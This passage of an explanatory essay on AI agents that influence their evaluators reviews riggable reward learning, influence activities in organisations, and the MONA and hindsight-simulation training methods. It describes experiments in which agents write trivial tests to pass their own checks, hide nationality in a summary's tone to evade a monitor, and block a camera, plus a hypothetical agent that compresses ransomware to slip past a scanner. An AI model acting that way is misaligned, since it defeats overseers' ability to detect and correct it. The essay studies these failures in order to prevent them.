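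Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the swap because it will then be rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

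A riggable process can lead an agent to give up reward by any standard. If asking the mother carries a 1-point penalty, the child who knows both answers still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. But the penalty makes asking her worse by both the banker's standard and the doctor's.

An agent may also avoid learning the standard at all. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid with two parents, whom an agent could ask whether to be a banker or a doctor. The grid also held some money, worth 10 points to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor. An agent lost 0.1 points with each move. In one version both parents would say "doctor", but an agent that asked neither kept an even mixture of the banker and doctor reward functions. Agents learned to go straight to the money, which was worth 4.9 points under the mixture after deducting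 0.1 for the move. Under the doctor reward function, which either parent would have given them, they scored −0.1, when fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

The factory's panel might likewise be undecided about whether to judge the agent on cost or on the condition of the machines. An agent with low costs and worn machines could send its questions to the finance manager rather than the chief engineer. If it expected everyone to put the machines first, it could avoid raising the question. Neither tactic requires a false statement. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so a panel that can improve its scorecard during the term also gives the agent a chance to influence it. Defining the standard by what people would have decided under some default policy removes the agent's influence, but it requires the designers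 to settle much more in advance.

Protecting the choice of standard doesn't protect the evidence. In this theory, a reward function applies to the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, but the panel sees only a file. An agent can therefore raise its rating by deleting a vibration log, even if it never influenced the scorecard. Carroll and colleagues' account covers this case more naturally, since the missing log changes what the panel believes, and therefore θ.

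### Why the panel can't simply ignore it

A panel that knew about the shaping might divide every two-year rating by 1.7. An agent that spent seven months on shaping would then receive 17, the correct rating for its 17 months of maintenance. But dividing by a constant doesn't change which plan gets the highest rating. An agent that spent all 24 months on maintenance would receive 24 ÷ 1.7, or about 14.1, so an agent would still get a higher rating by giving up seven months of maintenance to shape the panel.

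The panel could instead give a rating of zero whenever it catches the agent shaping. If the chance of being caught is the same however much the agent shapes, the chance needed to make shaping not worthwhile is about 1% for a 12-month term, about 17% for a 24-month term, and about 51% for a five-year term. Longer terms therefore require much better detection, although in practice seven months of shaping would probably be easier to notice than one.

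Economists have studied the same problem among employees. In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Paul Milgrom (1988) noted that employment contracts usually don't compensate workers for decisions made after they join, although changing jobs is costly. When managers have discretion over those decisions, the affected employees waste time trying to sway the managers. Milgrom called this behaviour influence activities and argued that an efficient organisation limits managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to the employees and little to the organisation.

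Milgrom and John Roberts explain why managers find it difficult to ignore all attempts at influence, in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990). A manager might promise to promote the most productive worker so that everybody works hard. But when the time comes, the work is already done, and the manager would rather promote whoever looks best qualified for the new job. Workers anticipate this and put effort into polishing their credentials that would otherwise go into their current work. Managers also depend on employees for information, and the employees who know most about a decision are often those it affects.

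Milgrom and Roberts identify three harms from attempts to influence decisions. Employees spend time on them, managers make worse decisions because of distorted information, and organisations adopt rules that would be inefficient if nobody tried to influence anyone. In the factory, seven months of maintenance could be lost, the panel may renew a neglectful agent, and a panel that protects itself by refusing to read the agent's letters would also miss its explanations of the alarms. Like the manager, the panel also has trouble keeping promises. It could announce in January that it will ignore the letters, but in December it may face an ambiguous alarm log that only the agent can explain.

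An experiment in China gives unusually direct evidence that people respond to this incentive. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) studied 3,785 junior civil servants on two-year contracts with two provincial governments. Each civil servant had two supervisors, and the experiment randomly chose one of them as the evaluator, whose opinion would affect whether the civil servant got a permanent job. The supervisors weren't told who the evaluator was. Two-thirds of the civil servants learned this at the start, and the rest learned it only at the end.

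When the civil servants knew which of their two supervisors would evaluate them, that supervisor rated them significantly higher than the other did. When they didn't know, the gap did not appear, and their colleagues judged their work to be better. About a quarter of the civil servants dropped out of the study, mostly because they or their supervisors changed posts, but the drop-out rate was similar in the two groups. Corgnet, Martin and colleagues tested the same kind of theory in a laboratory in *On the Merit of Equal Pay*, and also found that influence activities were pervasive when employees could affect managers' decisions about rewards.

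Much of this influence took the form of real work. Civil servants put more effort into tasks the evaluator had assigned, while the evidence for flattery and personal favours was only suggestive. Wang and Huang model a similar shift in AI agents that divide a fixed amount of effort between aspects of quality that the evaluation measures and aspects it misses. They give each measured aspect i an effective weight of λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, and each unmeasured one (1 − λ)wᵢ. Here wᵢ is how much the aspect matters to the designer, rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, and λ is how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real objective, drives the agent's behaviour.

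Suppose vibration and corrosion matter equally (w = 1), the panel scores only vibration (r = 1), λ is 0.5, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The effective weights are then 1 for vibration and 0.5 for corrosion, so the agent puts 80% of its effort into vibration, although an even split would be best for the factory. An agent can do this without influencing anybody, but it becomes influence in Milgrom's sense when the agent also persuades the panel to leave corrosion off the scorecard.

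Employees bring their own interest in promotion to the job, but an AI agent's interest in its rating may come from training on such ratings. If so, a developer can weaken that interest directly by changing the training, which an employer can't do with an employee's interest in promotion.

### Incentive and intention

All these accounts describe incentives, meaning that a policy that influences the evaluator would earn more reward than one that doesn't. A particular agent may or may not respond to such an incentive. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive has no effect on behaviour if it does not enter the agent's decision problem. If letters never affected the score in training, the factory's agent may have learned nothing about their value, even if the real panel is easy to sway.

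An incentive depends on what would benefit the agent, whereas *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by the agent's reasons for an action. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent if that action were also guaranteed to produce the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to collect the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

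The same test applies to a reassuring letter. Suppose the engineers lock in a high rating before the agent writes. If the agent then stops writing such letters, the rating was probably one of its reasons. If it continues, the rating alone does not explain the letters. RL may have made reassuring language habitual, or the agent may think the letters help the engineers. The definition allows for several reasons at once. For example, someone might give to charity to help people, impress friends and reduce a tax bill, but keep the money if only one of these reasons applied.

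The difference matters when somebody blocks one form of influence. If the panel stops reading letters, an agent that intends to raise its rating has a reason to try something else, such as editing the sensor log. An agent that has only learned to write cheerful letters may keep writing them even though nobody reads them. The first agent might also try to influence a panel when the term is too short for the attempt to be worthwhile, if it overestimates how persuasive it is.

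Ward and colleagues also propose a test of intention that needs only the agent's behaviour. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent then acts differently. When a user told GPT-4, a 2023 language model from OpenAI, about a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, it advised calling for emergency help and not self-treating. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended aspirin. By this test, GPT-4's first answer was intended to get an ambulance to the user.

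The test can also give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but it refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." A naive reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. More likely, the extra sentence revealed what the text was about. Similarly, a message telling the factory's agent that its rating is locked could lead it to infer that the panel no longer reads its reassuring letters, and it might stop writing them for that reason.

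## The view that each step should be approved in advance

An agent gains from influencing its evaluator only if the evaluator has not yet decided the reward. One proposal is therefore to have an overseer set the reward for each action when the agent proposes it, based on a forecast of where the action will lead, and never revise that reward once the results come in. Supporters of this view know that forecasts are often wrong, but they would rather train an agent on mistaken forecasts than on a verdict the agent has had months to influence.

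Approval is used to train the agent, so a trained agent need not ask permission for everything it does. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes (2023) describes a version he learned from Holden Karnofsky. People audit a small share of the agent's proposed steps before anyone carries them out, and the agent takes the other steps on its own. Each audit changes only the thinking that led to that one proposal, and no training signal depends on what a step goes on to cause in the real world.

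### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates the rating a human overseer would give each possible action after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In chess, it would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, even if better ones exist. If the overseer rates carelessly, the agent does careless work. This failure should be milder than that of an agent with a slightly wrong goal, which has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it.

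Ought, which was building the AI research assistant Elicit, made a broader case in 2022 for supervising how a system works rather than its results. People already trust a lot of work on this basis. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, even though they had never seen a similar telescope succeed.

Ought's argument starts with tasks such as long-range forecasting, policy and AI alignment research, where collecting data on outcomes is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". If developers can train only on outcomes, AI will become good at predicting consequences 30 minutes ahead but stay poor at predicting them 30 years ahead. Where outcomes can be measured, a sufficiently capable system will eventually raise the measurements by whatever means is easiest, including compromising sensors and corrupting institutions.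 A business adviser trained on returns would face both problems. Ought instead proposes an adviser that copies decisions which look good to a supervisor beforehand, with AI tools to help the supervisor examine them.

This argument doesn't depend on step labels being a more efficient way to learn. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, interprets the theorem of Jia and colleagues to mean that the field's heavy investment in step labels makes up for weak algorithms rather than a mathematical limit. If so, better algorithms could remove step labels' advantage in learning speed, but they would not make a ten-year outcome arrive sooner or stop an agent from corrupting it.

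### What MONA changes

Rating every step doesn't by itself remove the incentive to influence later ratings. Ordinary RL adds up the ratings over the whole run, so an early action still earns credit for making later steps score well. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ICML 2025) proposes a training method that removes this credit. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

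MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which one action sets up a later action to earn a reward that neither would have earned alone. A chatbot can flatter a user for a better rating in a single step, so MONA does not prevent it.

In each state s, ordinary RL looks for the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for the steps that follow. The expectation in brackets is what gives an action credit for rewards it sets up. MONA drops the brackets and adds the overseer's forecast, so that the agent maximises only

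rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is any immediate reward, and rᴬ, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In a shorter post, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as moving all the agent's foresight out of the optimisation and into the reward. The agent can still carry out a long plan, because the overseer can approve each step as part of it.

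Suppose one action leads three steps later to a reward of 10, through a trick that the overseer doesn't foresee, and the overseer rates the action at 2. Another action is worth 4, and the overseer rates it correctly. With no discounting, ordinary RL credits the two actions with 10 and 4, so it reinforces the trick. MONA credits them with 2 and 4, so it reinforces the other action, even though the overseer never recognised the trick. If the 10 had been a real benefit, MONA would have given up 6 points of it. Most of the debate about MONA is over how often each case will arise.

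### The theorem on incentives

Farquhar and colleagues make the difference precise with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could get more reward by controlling that quantity directly. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the quantity, to a reward in the agent's objective.

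Under ordinary RL, an action at step i starts the chain

action i → state i → state i + 1 → … → state j → reward j,

where state i is the immediate result of the action. Every later reward counts, so the agent has a control incentive on every state and every reward from step i to the end of the run. Under MONA, the only rewards that count for this action are the immediate reward and the approval, and both depend on state i alone. The agent therefore has a control incentive on the immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval, but on nothing later. It has no incentive to make the overseer more generous at the next step, because the next step's approval counts only towards the next step's action.

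The same proof shows that under MONA the agent still has an incentive to control the approval, so it gains by making an action look better than it is. The result also holds only if the diagram is right. If the overseer waits to see how an action turned out before approving it, the diagram needs an arrow from later states to the approval, and the agent again has an incentive to control those states.

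The approach also depends on the training algorithm. In Carlsmith's example, Q-learning still responded to later days that its designers had set it to ignore. Farquhar and colleagues trained their language models with policy gradients and split each run into single steps before the update. If a developer then chose among trained agents by their final results, outcomes would still influence how the chosen agent behaves.

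### What the overseer may use

According to Farquhar and colleagues, an overseer can base approval on the agent's own explanation, an AI model's assessment, a large forecasting exercise or thousands of hours of research into what the action might cause. This work can be slow because it takes place in training. The overseer must not use the actual result, or step scores worked out backwards from results. This excludes several of the credit-assignment methods in Zhang's survey, including the Monte Carlo ones.

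Approval is safest when the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves an action only if it would help them do so. Farquhar and colleagues think this is usually too strict, since people can recognise a good plan that they couldn't have made. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.

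The overseer could also use a prediction market for the forecast, which would allow the agent to use cleverer strategies. But traders might notice a trick that the overseer has missed and correctly predict that it will earn a high score, which would lead the overseer to approve it. When Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on simulated outcomes, multi-step reward hacking returned.

Approval with foresight also answers Carroll and colleagues' clickbait objection to short horizons. An overseer who foresees that users will later be disappointed can give clickbait a low rating at once. If the overseer doesn't foresee this, a MONA agent will pick clickbait too.

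In the factory, an engineer would rate each proposed work order or letter before it went out, by how much it would probably help the plant, and that rating would be the agent's only reward for it. The panel could still vote at the end of the term, but its vote would not be used in training. The agent would therefore get no reward for swaying the panel with a reassuring letter, though it might get some for impressing the engineer who rated the letter.

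### An agent that writes its own tests

In their three main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary RL and MONA the same feedback, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards could affect earlier actions.

The first used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024, on short programming problems. The agent first wrote ten test cases. A frozen copy of the same model scored these for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote the code, and its reward was the fraction of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score. A separate set of good tests, not used in training, measured how well the code worked.

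After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent was cheating badly. Asked for a function to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later it switched to code that returned a fixed value. The MONA agent used Python's built-in sorting function. Across ten training runs for each method, ordinary RL got the higher training reward, but its code did worse on the separate tests.

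Both kinds of agent tried trivial tests during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced them. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both get a perfect score, worth 0.1 after weighting, and the agent's code passes 80% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Before the length penalty, ordinary RL credits the thorough tests with 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and the trivial tests with 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, while MONA credits both with 0.1.

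MONA therefore gave the agent no incentive to write either trivial tests or thorough ones. The MONA agent's tests covered more cases, such as single letters and whole sentences, probably because the model already tended to write sensible tests and training did not discourage this. A model that tended to write trivial tests before training might have kept writing them, since the scorer did not measure coverage.

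Farquhar and colleagues had also told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions, because the model was already good at these programming problems and would otherwise have had little to learn. They believe the instruction affected training in subtle ways.

### An agent that hides its reasons

The second experiment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read an invented application for a $5,000 loan and summarised the relevant facts. It then had to accept or reject the application using only the summary. Another copy of the model acted as the monitor and penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

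Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that using nationality would pay. They first labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, and then flipped 30% of the labels at random. Finally they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Cash flow therefore gave the correct answer 70% of the time, and nationality gave it 100% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so the best average score without nationality was

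0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4.

The MONA agent scored about 0.4 and the ordinary RL agent scored well above that, in five training runs each. Both almost completely avoided the monitor's penalty, which stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. To check what the ordinary RL agent was doing, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

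The ordinary RL agent had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For an applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio if the applicant was Welsh, but warned of very little disposable income if the applicant was English. The agent could then base its decision on the tone, although the monitor would find nothing to object to in any sentence of the summary.

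Of the experiments, this one most closely resembles an agent that shapes the evidence before a verdict. It also shows why step ratings alone are not enough. The ordinary RL agent got a rating on its summary too, and it satisfied the monitor while still using the summary to improve its later score.

In one version of the experiment, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the monitor's score by mistake and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary RL agent still hid nationality in the tone. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so it found the indirect route first. If so, removing the monitor's penalty would not have prevented the concealment, but removing the reward for the later decision did.

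Some of the cheating needed very little coordination between the two steps. Early in training, a frozen copy of the original model did nearly as well as the agent itself when it made the decisions from the agent's summaries. The agent had begun by writing summaries that would sway any similar model, and it later developed a code that it could read better than the frozen model could. An agent that writes to a human panel might also start with language that sways most readers.

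### An agent that can block the camera

The third experiment used a much simpler world, which allowed longer runs. An agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera pointed at the hole ends the run when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can then push both in.

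Suppose the intended behaviour takes 10 steps and the cheat takes 25. The intended behaviour earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 points and the cheat earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, so an agent that plans over the whole run will block the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from how well an agent acting as the designers intended would do from each position. They varied how many steps of future reward the agent took into account, from one step (MONA) to the whole run. With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box as intended. Agents that looked further ahead blocked the camera more often.

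Adding random errors to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable at the task. A somewhat longer horizon made up for this, and even with large errors there was a horizon at which the agent usually did the task without cheating. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it cheated less than an agent with very noisy approval. In another version, the agent had to put up to three boxes in front of the camera to block it. The more boxes the cheat required, the longer the horizon could safely be. A developer would rarely know how many steps the easiest cheat takes, so they would have to choose a cautious horizon.

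Farquhar and colleagues also started some neural-network agents with a policy of always blocking the camera. MONA trained them out of it in about as many steps as it took to teach new agents the task. This is evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, and doesn't just keep agents from discovering how to cheat.

The random errors in this experiment were probably less harmful than a real overseer's errors would be. People tend to make consistent errors, such as favouring a confident plan over a hesitant one, and an agent can learn these patterns.

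Farquhar and colleagues also tried to test whether MONA prevents collusion. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways to collude, including hints hidden in their opening bids, but never settled on one. They ended up bidding honestly under both ordinary RL and MONA, so the experiment was inconclusive.

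The three main experiments support the claim about incentives well, because the feedback was the same for both methods and the results matched the theorem. They are much weaker evidence about delay, because the language-model runs had only two steps, the correct answers were available at once, and nobody had to forecast what a decision would do a year later. Approvals that depend on such forecasts could be far less accurate than any in these tests.

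### Why catching the agent may not be enough

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. This works only if they recognise the bad behaviour, find a fix that doesn't ruin the agent, and replace the agent before it does serious harm. An agent that influences its evaluator makes the bad behaviour harder to recognise, because it has influenced the person who should notice it.

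Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to make a profit using a computer. It learns that it can earn money by emailing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but a scanner on outgoing code catches the ransomware. If the developer adds the scanner's alarms to the reward and continues with ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because compression earns credit for the later profit it makes possible.

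A MONA agent would get no credit for that profit. Even an overseer who has never thought about compressed malware has no reason to rate compressed code above uncompressed code, so the agent has no reason to learn the trick. The main attraction of advance approval is that the overseer has to recognise useful steps but doesn't need to anticipate every harmful one.

Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They advise developers not to combine monitor-based rewards with full-length RL unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning.

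The argument also relies on single steps being easier to judge and less dangerous than long plans. A single action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation, and the designers can choose steps small enough to limit the damage each one can do. If one "step" is a maintenance strategy for the whole year, the overseer faces nearly all the difficulties that approval was meant to avoid. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that the overseer can evaluate them accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm in any one of them. They admit that nobody knows how small those steps would have to be for a very capable agent.

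### Persuading the overseer

MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to make each proposal look as good as possible. Letting the agent explain its proposals gives the overseer more information but also gives the agent more opportunity to persuade. In Byrnes's account, the agent would first learn to explain its proposals clearly. Its explanations would then become more elaborate and gradually turn subtly manipulative, or outright false where the auditors couldn't check them.

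Byrnes still accepts Karnofsky's argument that this problem is milder than the one advance approval removes. Training would reward the agent for getting a high score on a proposal, but not for the proposal's later effects in the world, such as gains in money or influence.

Frequent judgments also give an overseer the chance to recover from a mistake. In the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, one of them gives the example of an agent that books restaurant tables. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu instead of the booking page. At the next step the overseer can see where the agent is and approve going back, so the agent wastes a click but still books the table. The same researcher also recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each click, which the theorem allows. Frequent judgments help less when an action's harm takes months to appear, because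 the overseer may approve hundreds more actions before seeing anything wrong with the first.

### Goals that come from elsewhere

MONA removes an incentive that RL would otherwise create, but an agent may have learned goals from other training. Farquhar and colleagues note that developers often try to give a model a character, and that such a model might pursue reward hacks that its RL training never encouraged. It might also reason about its situation and choose a single action that commits its later selves to a plan. Richard Ngo raised a similar worry about short-sighted training in 2020.

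Byrnes thinks this danger is large. If an agent thinks for hours before each proposal, training rewards it for planning well within those hours, understanding its own limits and predicting how the auditors will react. It could later use the same abilities for a goal of its own. Karnofsky thinks this is possible but noticeably less likely than trouble from training that directly rewards unintended results. The disagreement depends partly on how future systems will work. Byrnes expects them to learn more like a brain than like today's language models, and says the criticism may not apply to other designs.

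Approving each step in advance can also fail by chance, because the steps that look best to the overseer may happen to lead to a reward hack. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91. A short-sighted agent can therefore earn more reward by luck, and it could arrive at a reward hack the same way. They think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for reward hacks, but it prevents them from proving that MONA rules any out.

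### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA will usually get a lower score than one trained with ordinary RL on the same feedback, because MONA doesn't train it to maximise total reward. It would struggle to learn anything like Move 37, the winning move that experts at first took for a blunder when the Go program AlphaGo played it.

A MONA agent can still do better than the people who supervise it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals what an expert would achieve by taking over after it, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. Suppose the expert usually takes an action worth 5, but another action would be worth 7 if the expert took over afterwards. An agent that imitates the expert gets 5, while a MONA agent takes the second action and can make a similar improvement at every step. If the approval reflects what the best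 possible agent would achieve, the MONA agent is optimal.

These results require accurate approval, and small errors can add up. If each approval is wrong by at most ε, the agent may prefer an action worth up to 2ε less than the expert's choice, so the total loss over T steps can reach 2εT. With errors of up to 0.05, the agent could end up 10 points worse than the expert over 100 steps. This is the worst case, but an agent that picks the highest-rated action will tend to pick actions the overseer has overrated.

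Estimates of how much this approach would limit what an AI can do vary widely. Byrnes thinks a very advanced AI trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. Farquhar and colleagues think the approach is worth some loss of capability for strongly superhuman systems but say it needs more experiments. They point out that an agent trained this way may still work faster and on a larger scale than people, or think of a new strategy and explain to the overseer why it would work.

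Competition makes it hard for developers to accept even a moderate loss in performance. Ought observes that a developer can almost always improve any single measure by training a whole system on it. Researchers in computer vision and language processing first built systems from understandable parts, then replaced them with systems trained end to end. A developer who uses MONA will see a lower score on the usual measure, and the benefit will appear only in a good evaluation that played no part in training. For work with delayed results, that evaluation may take years.

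### Whether to use it now

Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA and recommended better monitoring first. Those agents were weak enough, and their work low-stakes enough, that developers could probably detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. The researchers made an exception for developers who care a great deal about one safety property, can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust the monitor to find them all.

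In April 2025, Google DeepMind listed MONA among its research on making AI systems easier to understand, as a way to keep their long-term planning comprehensible to people. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduced and extended the grid experiment. Both are research, not reports of MONA being used in a commercial product.

The advice depended on what agents could do at the time, and the time horizons METR measures have grown greatly since then. Developers who want to rely on monitoring today would have to show again that they can catch reward hacking in time. If they can't, they would need overseers who can forecast the effects of an agent's work well enough for MONA to be useful. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments did not test whether overseers can do this over months or years.

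## The view that judges should see a simulated future

An overseer who approves a step in advance has to forecast where it will lead, and the main evidence may be the agent's own explanation. In hindsight simulation, a separate model does the forecasting by producing a plausible consequence of the action, which the evaluator sees before rating the action. In the factory, an engineer would look at a simulated year of vibration readings, stoppages and repair bills before rating a new lubrication schedule.

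People usually find it easier to judge an outcome than to predict one. An engineer who can't tell whether longer greasing intervals will ruin the bearings can still see that a seized pump is a bad result. A simulation can also finish long before the real year ends, and nobody has to suffer the effects of bad advice. The simulator doesn't need good values, because it only has to predict. Liang and colleagues expect the method to improve as AI models get better at prediction. This would help with persuasive agents, because the progress that makes an agent better at swaying its evaluator would probably improve the simulator too.

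Liang and colleagues published their training method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in the Findings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. RLHS changes what the evaluator knows when giving the rating, whereas hindsight credit assignment uses a known ending to divide credit among earlier actions.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a user's conversation with an AI system ends at step k, and the user then acts for N more steps. Liang and colleagues define the user's utility as

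U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N,

where sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is the user's action, r is the reward and θ stands for the user's preferences. Let EU(s, z; θ) be the expected utility if the conversation leaves the world in state s and the user in state of mind z. The two values are then

foresight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

expected hindsight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from P(s | w).

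Here b is the user's belief about the world, and P is the simulator's prediction from its own information w.

The user's state of mind affects the foresight value in two ways. It influences what the user does next, which is legitimate because advice works by changing decisions. It also determines what the user expects to get, so the agent can raise the foresight value by making a false claim. The user's state of mind affects the hindsight value only through the user's decisions.

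For example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the one on offer doesn't have it. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot falsely says that the television has 8K, and the shopper is 90% sure that this is true, the foresight value of buying it is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

An honest answer leads the shopper to buy nothing, which has a value of 0. Training on foresight therefore favours the lie, while training on hindsight favours the honest answer, because a simulator that reads the product's specifications correctly gives the lie a value of −1.

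### Why the simulator must not see the conversation

Simulators make mistakes, but a mistake does less harm if the agent can't cause it. Suppose the simulator wrongly reports 8K resolution 20% of the time. The lie is then worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is still worse than honesty. But if the simulator's prompt included the conversation, the chatbot's confident claim might raise the error rate to 70%. The lie would then be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and training would favour it again.

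Liang and colleagues therefore keep the simulator's prediction independent of what the agent told the user, for example by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The user's decision can depend on the conversation, but its result depends only on the facts available to the simulator. They argue that the agent's own model can then serve as the simulator, because the agent gains nothing by trying to distort predictions that its words don't affect.

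The simulator's errors can still do harm even if the chatbot has no influence over them. If the simulator wrongly showed the television as having 8K resolution more than half the time, the chatbot would earn more reward on average by recommending it.

The evaluator also still remembers what the agent said. Seeing a simulated outcome can correct an evaluator's expectations, but it doesn't undo the agent's effect on the evaluator's values. If months of cheerful letters have led the factory's panel to care mainly about cost, the panel may give a high rating to a simulated future with low bills and worn machines.

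### What the theorem assumes

Liang and colleagues prove that a long enough view of the outcome brings an evaluator's choices close to those of an ideal evaluator who sees the whole future. They assume that rewards lie between a minimum and a maximum, that later rewards count for less, and that the evaluator is Boltzmann-rational. Such an evaluator may pick the worse of two outcomes, but does so less often as the difference between them grows. If outcomes A and B have total returns R_A and R_B, the evaluator who sees N steps of hindsight prefers A with a probability in the range

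σ(β(R_A − R_B ± c)), where c = γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β measures how consistent the evaluator is. With β = 1 and a true difference of 2, the ideal evaluator prefers A 88% of the time. If c is 1, the evaluator with limited hindsight prefers A between 73% and 95% of the time.

The error c is a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference in return, so it shrinks exponentially as N grows, but it can still be large after a simulated year. With one step per day and γ = 0.99, the fraction after a year is about 2.5%. With γ = 0.999, it is still 69%, and reducing it to 2.5% would take about ten simulated years.

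The theorem covers only the error from stopping the simulation too early. It has no term for a simulator that predicts the wrong outcome, or for an evaluator whose preferences have changed. It therefore supports the claim that seeing more of the future helps, but it doesn't show that an inaccurate simulation is good enough.

### How the training works

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each setting, the user chooses among three options. The chatbot has data on each option's price and eight features, such as a television's resolution, while the user has to ask about the features. The researchers deliberately left some entries unspecified, so the honest answer is sometimes that the information isn't available.

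The shopping version works as follows:

1. A simulated customer with one essential requirement talks to the chatbots of two stores.
2. After each conversation, the customer chooses one of the three products or buys nothing.
3. A world model, which is the simulator that supplies outcomes, reveals whether the chosen product meets the requirement.
4. The customer compares the two stores, taking both the conversations and the outcomes into account.
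5. The training algorithm makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of service the customer preferred.

Ordinary feedback leaves out the third step. RLHS has two versions of that step. In partial hindsight the customer gets limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchase was suitable, and in oracle hindsight the customer gets full information.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small language models from Meta. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and served as the world model. For each setting, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 separate examples for testing. They trained some chatbots with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns a reward model and uses it to score new responses. They trained others with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from the recorded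 comparisons.

Their measure of true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. If the product has the feature, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. If a customer pays $1,860 when a suitable television costs $1,438, the utility is 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

### Results with simulated customers

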